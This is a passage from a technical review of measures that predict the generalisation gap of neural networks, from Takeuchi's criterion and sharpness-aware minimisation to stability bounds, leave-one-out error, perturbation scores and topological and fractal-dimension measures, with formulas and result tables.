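Let w* be the weight with the lowest expected loss on new data, H the curvature there, and C the variance of the gradient from one example to another. The average gradient over m training examples has variance C/m, which moves the minimum of the training loss away from w* by some distance Δ. The average of Δ² is C/(mH²). Being off by Δ raises the loss on new data by ½HΔ², or C/(2mH) on average. It also lowers the training loss by the same amount, because the weight has adapted to the sample. The expected gap in loss is the sum of the two, C/(mH). With many weights, C and H become matrices and the formula is

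expected gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/m.

If the model's probabilities are exactly right, C equals H and the trace is the number of weights. A model with 1,000 weights trained on 10,000 examples would then have an expected gap of 0.1 in cross-entropy.

The curvature is in the denominator, so for a given amount of gradient noise, a sharper minimum means a smaller gap. Flat minima generalise better only if something else about them reduces the noise enough to compensate.

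Takeuchi's derivation requires a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks normally violate this, since swapping two hidden units gives different weights but the same function. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the conditions hold in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, and its output is almost a linear function of them:

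f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w⁰) + ∇f(x; w⁰)·(w − w⁰).

The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients ∇f for two inputs. It determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. In this regime the kernel stays almost constant, so training resembles fitting a linear model with fixed features. Outside this regime, the kernel changes as the network learns new features.

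Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures, without batch normalisation or data augmentation. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of closeness to the regime. The exact criterion would need about 200 terabytes of memory for an eight-layer residual network, so they used approximations for the larger networks. The table gives Kendall's τ between the gap in loss and the approximation that takes the least computation, tr(C)/tr(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix. F has the same form as C, but with labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, and it closely approximates the Hessian in most classifiers.

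| Network and images | Weights per example | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Two-layer, shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Three-layer linear with shortcuts, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Six-layer, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 269 | 0.55 |
| Eight-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| Eight-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |

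In the larger networks, neither trace correlated with the gap on its own, so the combination of noise and curvature matters. The criterion failed on the small nonlinear networks, as the theory predicts. Part of that failure comes from the approximation, since the exact criterion had a τ of 0.38 on the two-layer network. On the three-layer network, even the exact criterion had a τ of −0.43.

The role of the neural tangent kernel is less certain. All the networks with a low ratio of weights to examples were also tiny and used shrunken images. A high ratio does not guarantee that a network is in the kernel regime, and Naganuma and colleagues did not measure how much the kernel changed. More importantly, they computed the criterion on validation data, so it is not a generalisation measure in the usual sense. Its good correlations with the gap don't show that anyone can predict the gap from training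 data alone.

### Counting the directions that matter

Shoham and colleagues explain why the validation data makes such a difference. The ratio tr(C)/tr(F) roughly compares a network's squared errors with the uncertainty in its predictions. If the network gives every training label a probability of at least 99%, the ratio of squared errors to uncertainty on the training data is at most 0.02, even if the network is confidently wrong about many new images, where the ratio would be large. Computed on the training data, the ratio therefore predicts a small gap for a network that has memorised its training set, even when the actual gap is large.

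They propose keeping the part of the formula that training data can estimate. With weight decay of strength β, Takeuchi's formula for one weight becomes C/(m(H + β)). If C equals H, the gap is H/(m(H + β)), which does increase with sharpness. For many weights, this leads to the soft rank,

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + β),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above β and almost 0 if it is far below, so the soft rank is approximately the number of directions in which the data outweighs the penalty. For eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and β = 0.1, it is 2.41. Raising the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 1,000 increases the trace from 11 to 1,001 but the soft rank only to 2.42.

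The expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by m as m grows, provided that β is small, the network is calibrated (its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies), and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. The log-determinant, ½Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/β), is a related measure that also grows slowly once an eigenvalue is large.

To test these measures, Shoham and colleagues trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They reduced every image to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full Fisher matrix. They varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and used 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 training examples. All the measures in the next table use only training data.

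| Measure | τ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, block approximation | 0.78 |
| Log-determinant, diagonal only | 0.72 |
| Soft rank, diagonal only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The differences are large, but the comparison favours the top five measures. Their formulas include the weight decay β, which varied by a factor of ten million at each training-set size. Stronger weight decay tends to reduce both the soft rank and the gap, so part of the τ of 0.84 could come from β itself. Comparing networks with equal weight decay would show how much the curvature contributes. The correlation also weakened as overfitting increased, which is a problem when predicting the gap for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

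### Does making a network flatter help?

Researchers can also test whether sharpness affects generalisation by changing it deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights. At each step, it

1. computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch;
2. moves the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖, approximately the worst change of length ρ;
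3. computes the gradient at this new point;
4. returns to the original weights and takes a normal training step using the second gradient.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary SGD, SAM, and two modified versions of SAM, one that uses adaptive sharpness and their own, which is based on Rényi sharpness. The table gives the average percentage test accuracy over five runs.

| Network and images | SGD | SAM | Adaptive SAM | Rényi SAM |
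|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.68 | 93.44 | 93.62 | 93.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.36 | 96.95 | 96.79 | 97.13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.60 | 74.86 | 75.20 | 75.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.47 | 83.55 | 83.56 | 83.67 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 59.62 | 60.70 | 62.56 | 63.33 |

SAM improved accuracy on every task, by up to 2.3 points. It computes two gradients per step, so it used about twice as much computation as SGD for the same number of passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies found SAM still did better when SGD trained for twice as long.

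The results for Rényi SAM provide little evidence about the entropy itself. The method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients to save time. With the orders that Zhang and colleagues used, the resulting formula moves the weights in the same direction as SAM and changes only the step length.

SAM's training procedure helps networks generalise, but it changes more than their sharpness. It alters every gradient, so the network follows a different path during training and learns a different function. Raw sharpness alone cannot explain the improvement, because rescaling the weights can change raw sharpness without affecting the gap.

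Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) tested the connection more directly in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. According to Naganuma and colleagues' summary, SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the largest eigenvalue, but the generalisation benefit disappeared at large batch sizes. Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue. So, at least for this kind of sharpness, a flatter minimum was neither sufficient nor necessary for better generalisation.

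## Does stability to changes in the data predict the gap?

Sharpness describes the effect of changing a network's weights after training, whereas algorithmic stability describes the effect of leaving out or replacing a training example. If a network has memorised an example, its loss on that example should rise a lot when it is trained without it, but the loss should change little if the network has learned a pattern that many examples share.

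### Why a stable algorithm has a small gap

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the strictest version, uniform stability. Let S be a training set of n examples and S′ the same set with one example, zᵢ, replaced by another, z′. Write ℓ(S, z) for the loss on z after training on S. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε if

|ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S′, z)| ≤ ε

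for every training set, every replacement and every z. (Their definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which changes the constant by at most a factor of 2.)

The proof that ε limits the expected gap takes only a few lines. Suppose z′ is a fresh example from the same source as the training data. The average loss on new data is E[ℓ(S, z′)], and the average training loss is E[ℓ(S, zᵢ)]. Since zᵢ and z′ come from the same source, swapping their names changes no average, so E[ℓ(S, zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(S′, z′)]. Therefore

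expected gap = E[ℓ(S, z′) − ℓ(S′, z′)] ≤ ε.

The first term is the loss on an example left out of training, and the second is the loss on the same example when it was included. The formula is exact up to the inequality, so the average change in loss equals the expected gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also proves this result.

Stability can explain good generalisation where the VC dimension cannot. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the most common label among its k closest training examples, has an infinite VC dimension. But Bousquet and Elisseeff note that it is very stable, because each training example affects only the predictions near it.

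The theorem applies only to a smooth loss, not to the error on a single example, which can only jump between 0 and 1. It also bounds only the average gap over all possible training sets, so one particular network can have a larger gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that the average squared gap is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the average change in the loss on an example when another replaces it in the training set. If that change is 0.01 and n = 50,000, the expected gap is at most 0.01, but the bound on the root-mean-square gap is 0.17.

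### The bound for gradient descent

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated how stable SGD is. Their simplest result requires three properties of the loss on each example, as a function of the weights:

- It is convex, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
- It is L-Lipschitz, so moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld.
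- It is β-smooth, so moving the weights by d changes the gradient by at most βd.

Imagine two training runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices, on two training sets that differ in one example. Each step uses one example and has size α. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. For a convex loss and α ≤ 2/β, this cannot move them further apart. With probability 1/n, they use the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL. On average, the distance grows by at most 2αL/n per step, and a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. The result is

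ε ≤ (2L²/n)·Σαₜ.

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and 50,000 examples, this gives (2/50,000) × 10 = 0.0004. The limit is so low partly because the training is too short to use more than 2% of the examples. After 100 passes through the data, or 5 million steps, the limit would be 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

### Why the bound says little about neural networks

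The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so a step on the same example can also move the two runs further apart. Each step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 10, that is a factor of up to 1.1 per step, or about 2 × 10⁴¹ after 1,000 steps.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by requiring the step size to shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t is the number of the step. They also use the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the example that differs, and until then the two runs are identical. For a loss between 0 and 1, they get

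ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) · T^(βc/(βc + 1))

after T steps. With L = 1, β = 10, c = 0.1 and 5 million steps on 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.04. That is not vacuous, but it is about 600 times what the convex formula gives for the same steps. The steps are also unrealistically small, since all 5 million together can move the weights by a distance of at most 1.6.

Uniform stability takes no account of the labels. The random-label experiment exposed this problem, and a better analysis of non-convex training would not fix it. The theorem also covers data with random labels, on which the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points. So if the loss is the error rate, ε for this training procedure must be about 0.9 or more. The same ε applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. The bound for SGD does depend on the number of steps, but that number differed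 only by a small constant factor between true and random labels.

A useful measure therefore has to capture stability on the actual training data. The table lists the main candidates, from those based on changes in the training set to those based on changes in the network's inputs.

| Quantity | Computation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights of two networks whose training sets differ in one example | Two training runs | A limit that holds for all such pairs also limits the expected gap, if the loss is Lipschitz |
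| Leave-one-out error | One training run per example; a single model in special cases | On average, equals the true error after training on n − 1 examples |
| Certified stability | A constant number of runs, with an interval for each weight | Limits the expected gap with stated probability |
| Gradient disparity between batches | Five gradients | Covers one training step, not the gap |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes | Derivatives of the outputs for each input | Bounds exist for related quantities; the average itself has only a correlation |
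| Accuracy on increasingly perturbed training examples | Running the network on part of the training set | None, only a correlation |

### Retraining with an example replaced

Hardt and colleagues carried out the two-run comparison on image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on a small language model. They trained one network on the original data and another with one random training example replaced, using the same random seed, and recorded the distance between their weights every 100 steps. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and it often rose together with the gap.

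They give no correlation coefficient, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. Both the distance and the gap start near zero and tend to grow during training, so they would rise together even if they were unrelated. Halving the step size also roughly halved the gap, as the convex bound suggests. But they compared the runs after equal numbers of passes through the data, by which point the networks trained with smaller steps may have fitted the data less closely.

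### Leaving out every example in turn

One computes the leave-one-out error by training the network n times, each time without one of the n training examples, and testing it on the example left out. Subtracting the training error gives an estimate of the gap without a held-out set. For CIFAR-10, this would take 50,000 training runs.

Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, avoid the retraining for networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, which behave almost like linear models. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights and A = K(K + λI)⁻¹. If the model predicts f(xᵢ) for an example with target yᵢ, its error without that example would have been

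(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ).

The number Aᵢᵢ is the share of the prediction that comes from the example's own label. Suppose the target is 1, the prediction is 0.9 and Aᵢᵢ is 0.8. The error without the example is then 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, five times the training error. If the model fits every target perfectly and λ is zero, the formula becomes 0/0, but Bachmann and colleagues derive its limit, (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. A model can therefore have zero training error but a large leave-one-out error.

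For infinitely wide five-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the leave-one-out error closely followed the test error from 500 to 20,000 training examples. It also followed the test error almost perfectly as more of the labels were randomised. However, each left-out prediction was compared with the original label, which someone with a noisy dataset would not have.

They also tried ordinary networks, but retrained only the last layer, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The earlier layers had either been trained on ImageNet or kept their random starting weights. The table gives percentage accuracies.

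| Network | ImageNet features: test | Leave-one-out | Random features: test | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| VGG-16 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 49.9 |

The leave-one-out estimates are within 2 percentage points of the test accuracy and rank all eight cases correctly. Unlike most measures, they need no fitted line to convert them to percentage points. The leave-one-out error is therefore a good substitute for a held-out set when only the last layer is trained, but the formula does not cover a network that learns its features from the same examples.

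For such networks, influence functions estimate the effect of giving one example more or less weight without retraining, but this is also difficult. *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (2025) approximates an example's influence by summing its squared gradient length over the whole training run, but describes even this as computationally demanding for deep models. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) constructs intervals guaranteed to contain the true leave-one-out effect under certain conditions, but finds that the usual version of these intervals becomes vacuous for deep networks. *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks* (2026) also rejects exact retraining because it takes too much computation, and tracks a proxy for leave-one-out stability during training instead.

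### Certifying stability on the data at hand

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) replace these estimates with a certificate, a guaranteed limit on ε(S), the stability on the actual training set S. They track an interval for every weight throughout training and derive the limit from the final intervals, which contain every network that training could have produced if up to k examples had been replaced.

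That alone does not limit the expected gap, which is an average over training sets. They therefore consider every other training set S* as well, but discount its instability by the number of examples, d, in which it differs from S:

B = max ε(S*)·e^(−βd), over all S*,

where β is now a constant chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most

B · exp(β√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

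With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n.

The discount largely solves the problem with labels. Randomising all the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes changes about 45,000 of them, so the instability of the resulting training set is multiplied by e⁻²⁰¹. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other provable ones, on tasks up to training a classification layer on top of a large language model. Their bounds do not require a convex loss, but the weight intervals must stay finite. Like other bounds, theirs may rank networks in the wrong order.

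### Comparing gradients between batches

Comparing gradients is far cheaper than retraining. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, consider two training batches that SGD could use for its next step. A step on batch 1 usually leaves a higher loss on batch 2 than a step on batch 2 itself would. If this difference stays large, each step is learning details of one batch that do not help with the other. They prove a PAC-Bayesian limit on the difference for networks with Gaussian noise in the weights, and the main term in it is the distance between the two gradients,

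‖g₁ − g₂‖₂.

This distance is the gradient disparity. To compute it, one rescales the losses within each of five training batches, calculates each batch's gradient at the current weights, and averages the distance over the ten pairs of gradients. The theorem covers a single step, so the connection between gradient disparity and a finished network's gap is only a correlation.

During one training run of a four-layer network on MNIST, gradient disparity had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with the gap in loss and 0.734 with the gap in error. These points come from successive moments of one run, so the result has the same weakness as the two-run experiment. Comparisons between networks are more informative. Across CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes, all trained to a loss below 0.01, the correlation with test error was 0.893, and test error is almost the same as the gap in these networks.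 Across convolutional networks of different widths, the correlation was 0.939, but here Forouzesh and Thiran normalised the disparity by the number of weights. Wider networks had lower test error, so the normalisation could account for part of the correlation.

Forouzesh and Thiran acknowledge that gradient disparity becomes uninformative when the gradients are very small. A network that has memorised random labels perfectly has almost no gradient on any batch, so its disparity is also close to zero. This matters less for their intended use, deciding when to stop training. They tested this on a small set of knee scans against five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks and holds out a different fifth of the data each time. Stopping by gradient disparity raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.6 to 2.0 points on three diagnoses. But the scores varied by about 1 to 4 points between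 repeated runs, and each cross-validation network had a fifth less training data.

Gradient variance is closely related and performed similarly as a stopping rule. The large 2019 comparison also includes gradient-noise measures.

### Sensitivity to changed inputs

The finished network's response to a changed input is another kind of stability. Margins measure the distance to the nearest change of answer, while input sensitivity measures how much the output changes on average. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used the Jacobian, J, the matrix of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. Its size is

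‖J‖_F = √(ΣJᵢⱼ²).

If every pixel receives a little independent noise with variance v, the squared change in the probabilities is about v·‖J‖²_F on average.

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, including 2,160 that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. They varied the width, depth, activation function, starting weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Their scatter plots show larger gaps in networks with larger Jacobian norms on every dataset. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Random labels, training without augmentation, and computing each gradient from the full training set all tended to increase both the gap and the norm. They also counted how often hidden units switched on or off as an image shifted sideways, but this measure worked less well because it depended strongly on the size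 of the network.

However, the norm is an average over test images, so it requires new data, though not labels. The same is true of counting how often two separately trained networks disagree. The new data probably matters a great deal. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the norm is small wherever the network is confident. A network that has memorised random labels is also confident on its training images, so averaging the norm over those images could easily fail to distinguish it from a network that generalises. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores, which lacks this factor, was less predictive.

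*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the idea to convolutional networks and finds that sensitivity predicts test loss even when measured before training. This could help someone choose an architecture without training every candidate. But an untrained network has not seen any labels, so its sensitivity is the same whether the labels are true or random.

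### Perturbation response curves

Larger changes to the training examples can reveal differences that derivatives miss. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, mix each training image x with another image x′ from the same class:

(1 − α)x + αx′, with α increasing from 0 to 0.5.

The perturbation response curve is the network's accuracy on the mixed images at each α. The mixing can also combine images from different classes, or activations at a hidden layer instead of pixels.

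To turn the curve into a single number, they rescale α to run from 0 to 1 and plot the accumulated area under the curve up to each point. For an ideal network, whose accuracy is always 1, this plot is a straight diagonal line. The Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality, is the area between the diagonal and the network's plot, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 for the ideal network and rises as accuracy falls.

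Suppose one network's accuracy drops steadily from 100% to 60% as the mixture gets stronger, while another's stays at 100% until halfway and then drops steadily to 60%. Their Gi-scores are 0.133 and 0.033, respectively. Both networks have 60% accuracy on the strongest mixture, so testing only that mixture would not distinguish them. The related Pal-score compares the accumulated area over the strongest 60% of perturbations with that over the weakest 10%.

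Schiff and colleagues tested these scores on the 550 networks of the 2020 competition. The table gives each score's conditional mutual information with the gap, multiplied by 100. The winning entry combined accuracy at α = 0.5 with an index of how well the classes form separate clusters. The last column combines the first and third columns.

| Networks and images | Gi, same class, pixels | Gi, different classes, first layer | Accuracy at α = 0.5 | Competition winner | Gi and accuracy |
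|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 7.88 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 30.54 | 22.59 | 14.18 | 25.86 | 33.16 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 41.75 | 12.17 | 22.75 | 32.05 | 38.08 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 22.97 | 12.58 | 30.30 | 31.79 | 33.76 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 11.46 | 8.39 | 19.51 | 15.92 | 20.33 |
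| Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | 42.44 | 7.52 | 35.30 | 43.99 | 40.06 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 16.21 | 4.68 | 9.99 | 12.59 | 13.19 |
| VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 5.10 | 16.16 | 7.75 | 9.24 | 10.30 |
| Average | 21.41 | 11.49 | 17.48 | 21.43 | 23.62 |

The best single Gi-score matched the competition winner on average, and the combination did better. But same-class mixing gave almost no information about the gap for the VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10, where mixing different classes at the first layer worked better. Choosing the right version for a new architecture would require networks with known gaps. Schiff and colleagues also tried many combinations on the same networks, so the highest averages may be somewhat inflated.

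The scores need only the network's predictions on part of the training set, and each calculation took well under five minutes. Scores based on mixing images predicted the gap better than those based on adding Gaussian noise, probably because mixing, like constrained margins, changes images in directions in which real images vary.

In a second experiment, Schiff and colleagues measured the gap on test images they had rotated, shifted or recoloured, and computed the Gi-score from the same kind of change to the training images. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the Gi-score predicted this gap better than the mean accuracy on the changed training images did. They concede that no theory yet explains when their scores should rank networks correctly.

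## Do activation patterns and training paths predict the gap?

Perturbation scores need only a network's outputs, whereas topological measures use either its units' responses to the training images or the path its weights follow during training. Researchers treat either kind of data as a cloud of points and describe the cloud's shape. They mainly use persistent homology, which tracks clusters and holes as points farther and farther apart are joined.

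### Persistent homology on four points

We can build a Vietoris–Rips complex from the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and diagonals of 5. We choose a distance r, join every pair of corners at most r apart, and fill in every triangle whose three sides are present. We then let r grow from 0.

| r | What appears | Separate pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four isolated points | 4 | 0 |
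| 3 | The two short sides | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | The two long sides, which close the rectangle | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | The diagonals, and with them the filled triangles | 1 | 0 |

The hole is born at r = 4 and dies at r = 5. Its life is 5 − 4 = 1, and its midlife, the point halfway between birth and death, is 4.5. All four pieces are born at r = 0. Two die at r = 3 and one at r = 4, each by merging with another, and the last never dies. The persistence diagram lists all these births and deaths, with pieces as dimension-0 features and holes as dimension-1 features.

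### Treating correlated units as neighbours

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, applied this method to the units of trained networks:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activation of every unit. In a convolutional layer, the "unit" is the average output of one filter.
2. Compute the correlation between every two units over the training set. Strongly correlated units count as close together, even if no connection links them in the network.
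3. Let the joining distance grow, and record the birth bᵢ and death dᵢ of each of the C holes.
4. Compute the average life, λ = (1/C)·Σ(dᵢ − bᵢ), and the average midlife, μ = (1/C)·Σ(dᵢ + bᵢ)/2.
5. Predict the gap as ĝ = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, with coefficients from a linear regression on networks whose gaps are known.

A hole needs a ring of at least four units in which neighbours respond to similar images but units on opposite sides do not.

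Corneanu and colleagues tested the formula on networks that recognise objects, recognise facial muscle movements, or label every pixel of an image (semantic segmentation). The networks ranged from two convolutional layers to VGG-16 and ResNet-18. To get a wider range of gaps, they trained each network on 30%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The gap had an average correlation of −0.76 with λ and 0.82 with μ, so networks with smaller gaps tended to have longer-lived holes that formed at smaller distances.

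When they left out one trained network at a time, the predictions were off by 8.5 percentage points on average for object recognition, 5.5 for faces and 4.6 for segmentation. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for object recognition when the coefficients came entirely from other datasets.

| Left out of the fit | Two-layer | Four-layer | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
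| One trained network | 7.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| All of SVHN | 10.9 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| All of an ImageNet subset | 8.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Over these four architectures, the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.5 points, and for the four-layer network it twice exceeded 20. Corneanu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each architecture and do not report testing one architecture's coefficients on another.

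Even for a network that misclassifies half of all images, which is the hardest case, an estimate from just 22 labelled images would be off by about 8.5 points on average. They therefore greatly overstate the accuracy of their estimates when they describe their errors as no worse than those of a labelled test set.

Like the margin regression, this one needs networks with known test results. In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021), Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues object to this requirement and consider the method's error too high for practical use. In addition, Corneanu and colleagues lowered the learning rate whenever test performance stopped improving, so the test data influenced the networks themselves.

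### Richer summaries of the same diagram

Two averages are a crude description of a diagram with thousands of points. In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) tried eleven combinations of summaries on 150 networks from the 2020 competition. Of these, 96 were VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 were Network in Network models trained on SVHN. They defined the distance between two units as 1 minus the absolute value of the units' correlation.

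The best summaries were the averages and standard deviations of the births and deaths, sometimes with their squares. Only the standard deviations and squares are new compared with the earlier method, because a linear fit on average births and deaths is equivalent to one on λ and μ. Summaries that emphasise the longest-lived features did worse. Short-lived features, which topologists often dismiss as noise, seem to carry information about the gap here.

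The next table compares the best topological summaries with the competition's three winning entries. Ballester and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each method on half of the networks and computed R² on the other half.

| Method | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Network in Network, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Best topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex (consistency of internal representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
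| Always Generalize (accuracy on altered training images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn (graph of internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological summaries came second on both tasks, and no winning entry ranked that high on both. But the best combination differed between the tasks, and Ballester and colleagues chose it by its R² on the left-out networks, so the values of 0.56 and 0.93 are somewhat optimistic. On CIFAR-10, simply measuring accuracy on altered training images worked far better.

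Depth also explains part of the success. In the plots, the networks cluster cleanly by number of convolutional layers or blocks, so a regression can do well just by recognising the depth. Within each cluster, networks with later and less scattered deaths tended to have smaller gaps, although Ballester and colleagues give no correlation for this. They argue that late deaths mean weakly correlated units, and so more varied learned features. This trend is hard to reconcile with Corneanu and colleagues' finding that a later midlife goes with a larger gap. Both can hold for the same holes only if, as the gap shrinks, births move earlier by more than deaths move later.

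### The path of the weights

Persistent homology can also describe the weights. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues computed a persistence diagram from a network's weights after every training step and added up the distances between consecutive diagrams. For fully connected networks, this running total had an average correlation above 0.8 with validation accuracy on every dataset. But the result has the same weakness as the two-run stability experiment, since the running total and accuracy both tend to rise during training anyway. The correlation is also with accuracy, not the gap.

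Most research on training paths has used fractal dimension. Let N(ε) be the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover a set. The box-counting dimension is

D = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε), as ε approaches 0.

Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a smooth curve (D = 1) and quadruples the number needed to cover a filled square (D = 2). A very jagged path lies in between. If a few boxes cover the path, it contains few substantially different networks, so a bound has fewer cases to allow for.

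Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that almost all bounds of this kind have the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants,

largest gap on the path ≲ √[(C + I + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, C is the complexity of the path, and I measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. I is necessary because the data helped to choose the path.

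In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Şimşekli and colleagues. In 2021, Birdal and colleagues found a practical way to estimate the dimension. Their method samples k points from the path and connects them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest tree of straight lines that joins them all. If the tree's length grows like k^m, the dimension is about 1/(1 − m). For points on a straight line, the length levels off as k grows, so m = 0 and the dimension is 1. For points in a filled square, the length grows like √k, so m = 0.5 and the dimension is 2. The method is linked to persistent homology because the tree's edge lengths equal the distances at which pieces die. In the rectangle, these are 3, 3 and 4, so the tree's length is 10.

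In 2023, Dupuis and colleagues replaced the ordinary distance between weight vectors with one based on loss. Under this distance, two sets of weights are close if they have similar losses on each training example, even if the weights differ.

### When fractal dimension fails

Tan and colleagues repeated the main experiment behind these measures. They trained networks to convergence with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size, trained them for another 5,000 steps, and estimated the dimension of the training path over those steps. The table gives Kendall's τ between the measures and the gap. The housing networks predict Californian house prices, so their gap is a difference in loss.

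| Network and data | Dimension, ordinary distance | Dimension, loss-based | Weight norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer, housing | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Seven-layer, housing | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Five-layer, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| Seven-layer, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

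In all three image experiments, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training, tracked the gap more closely than either dimension did. For AlexNet, the correlation between the loss-based dimension and the gap even had the wrong sign, because several networks with high learning rates had a small gap but a very high dimension. Tan and colleagues could not explain why earlier experiments had not shown this.

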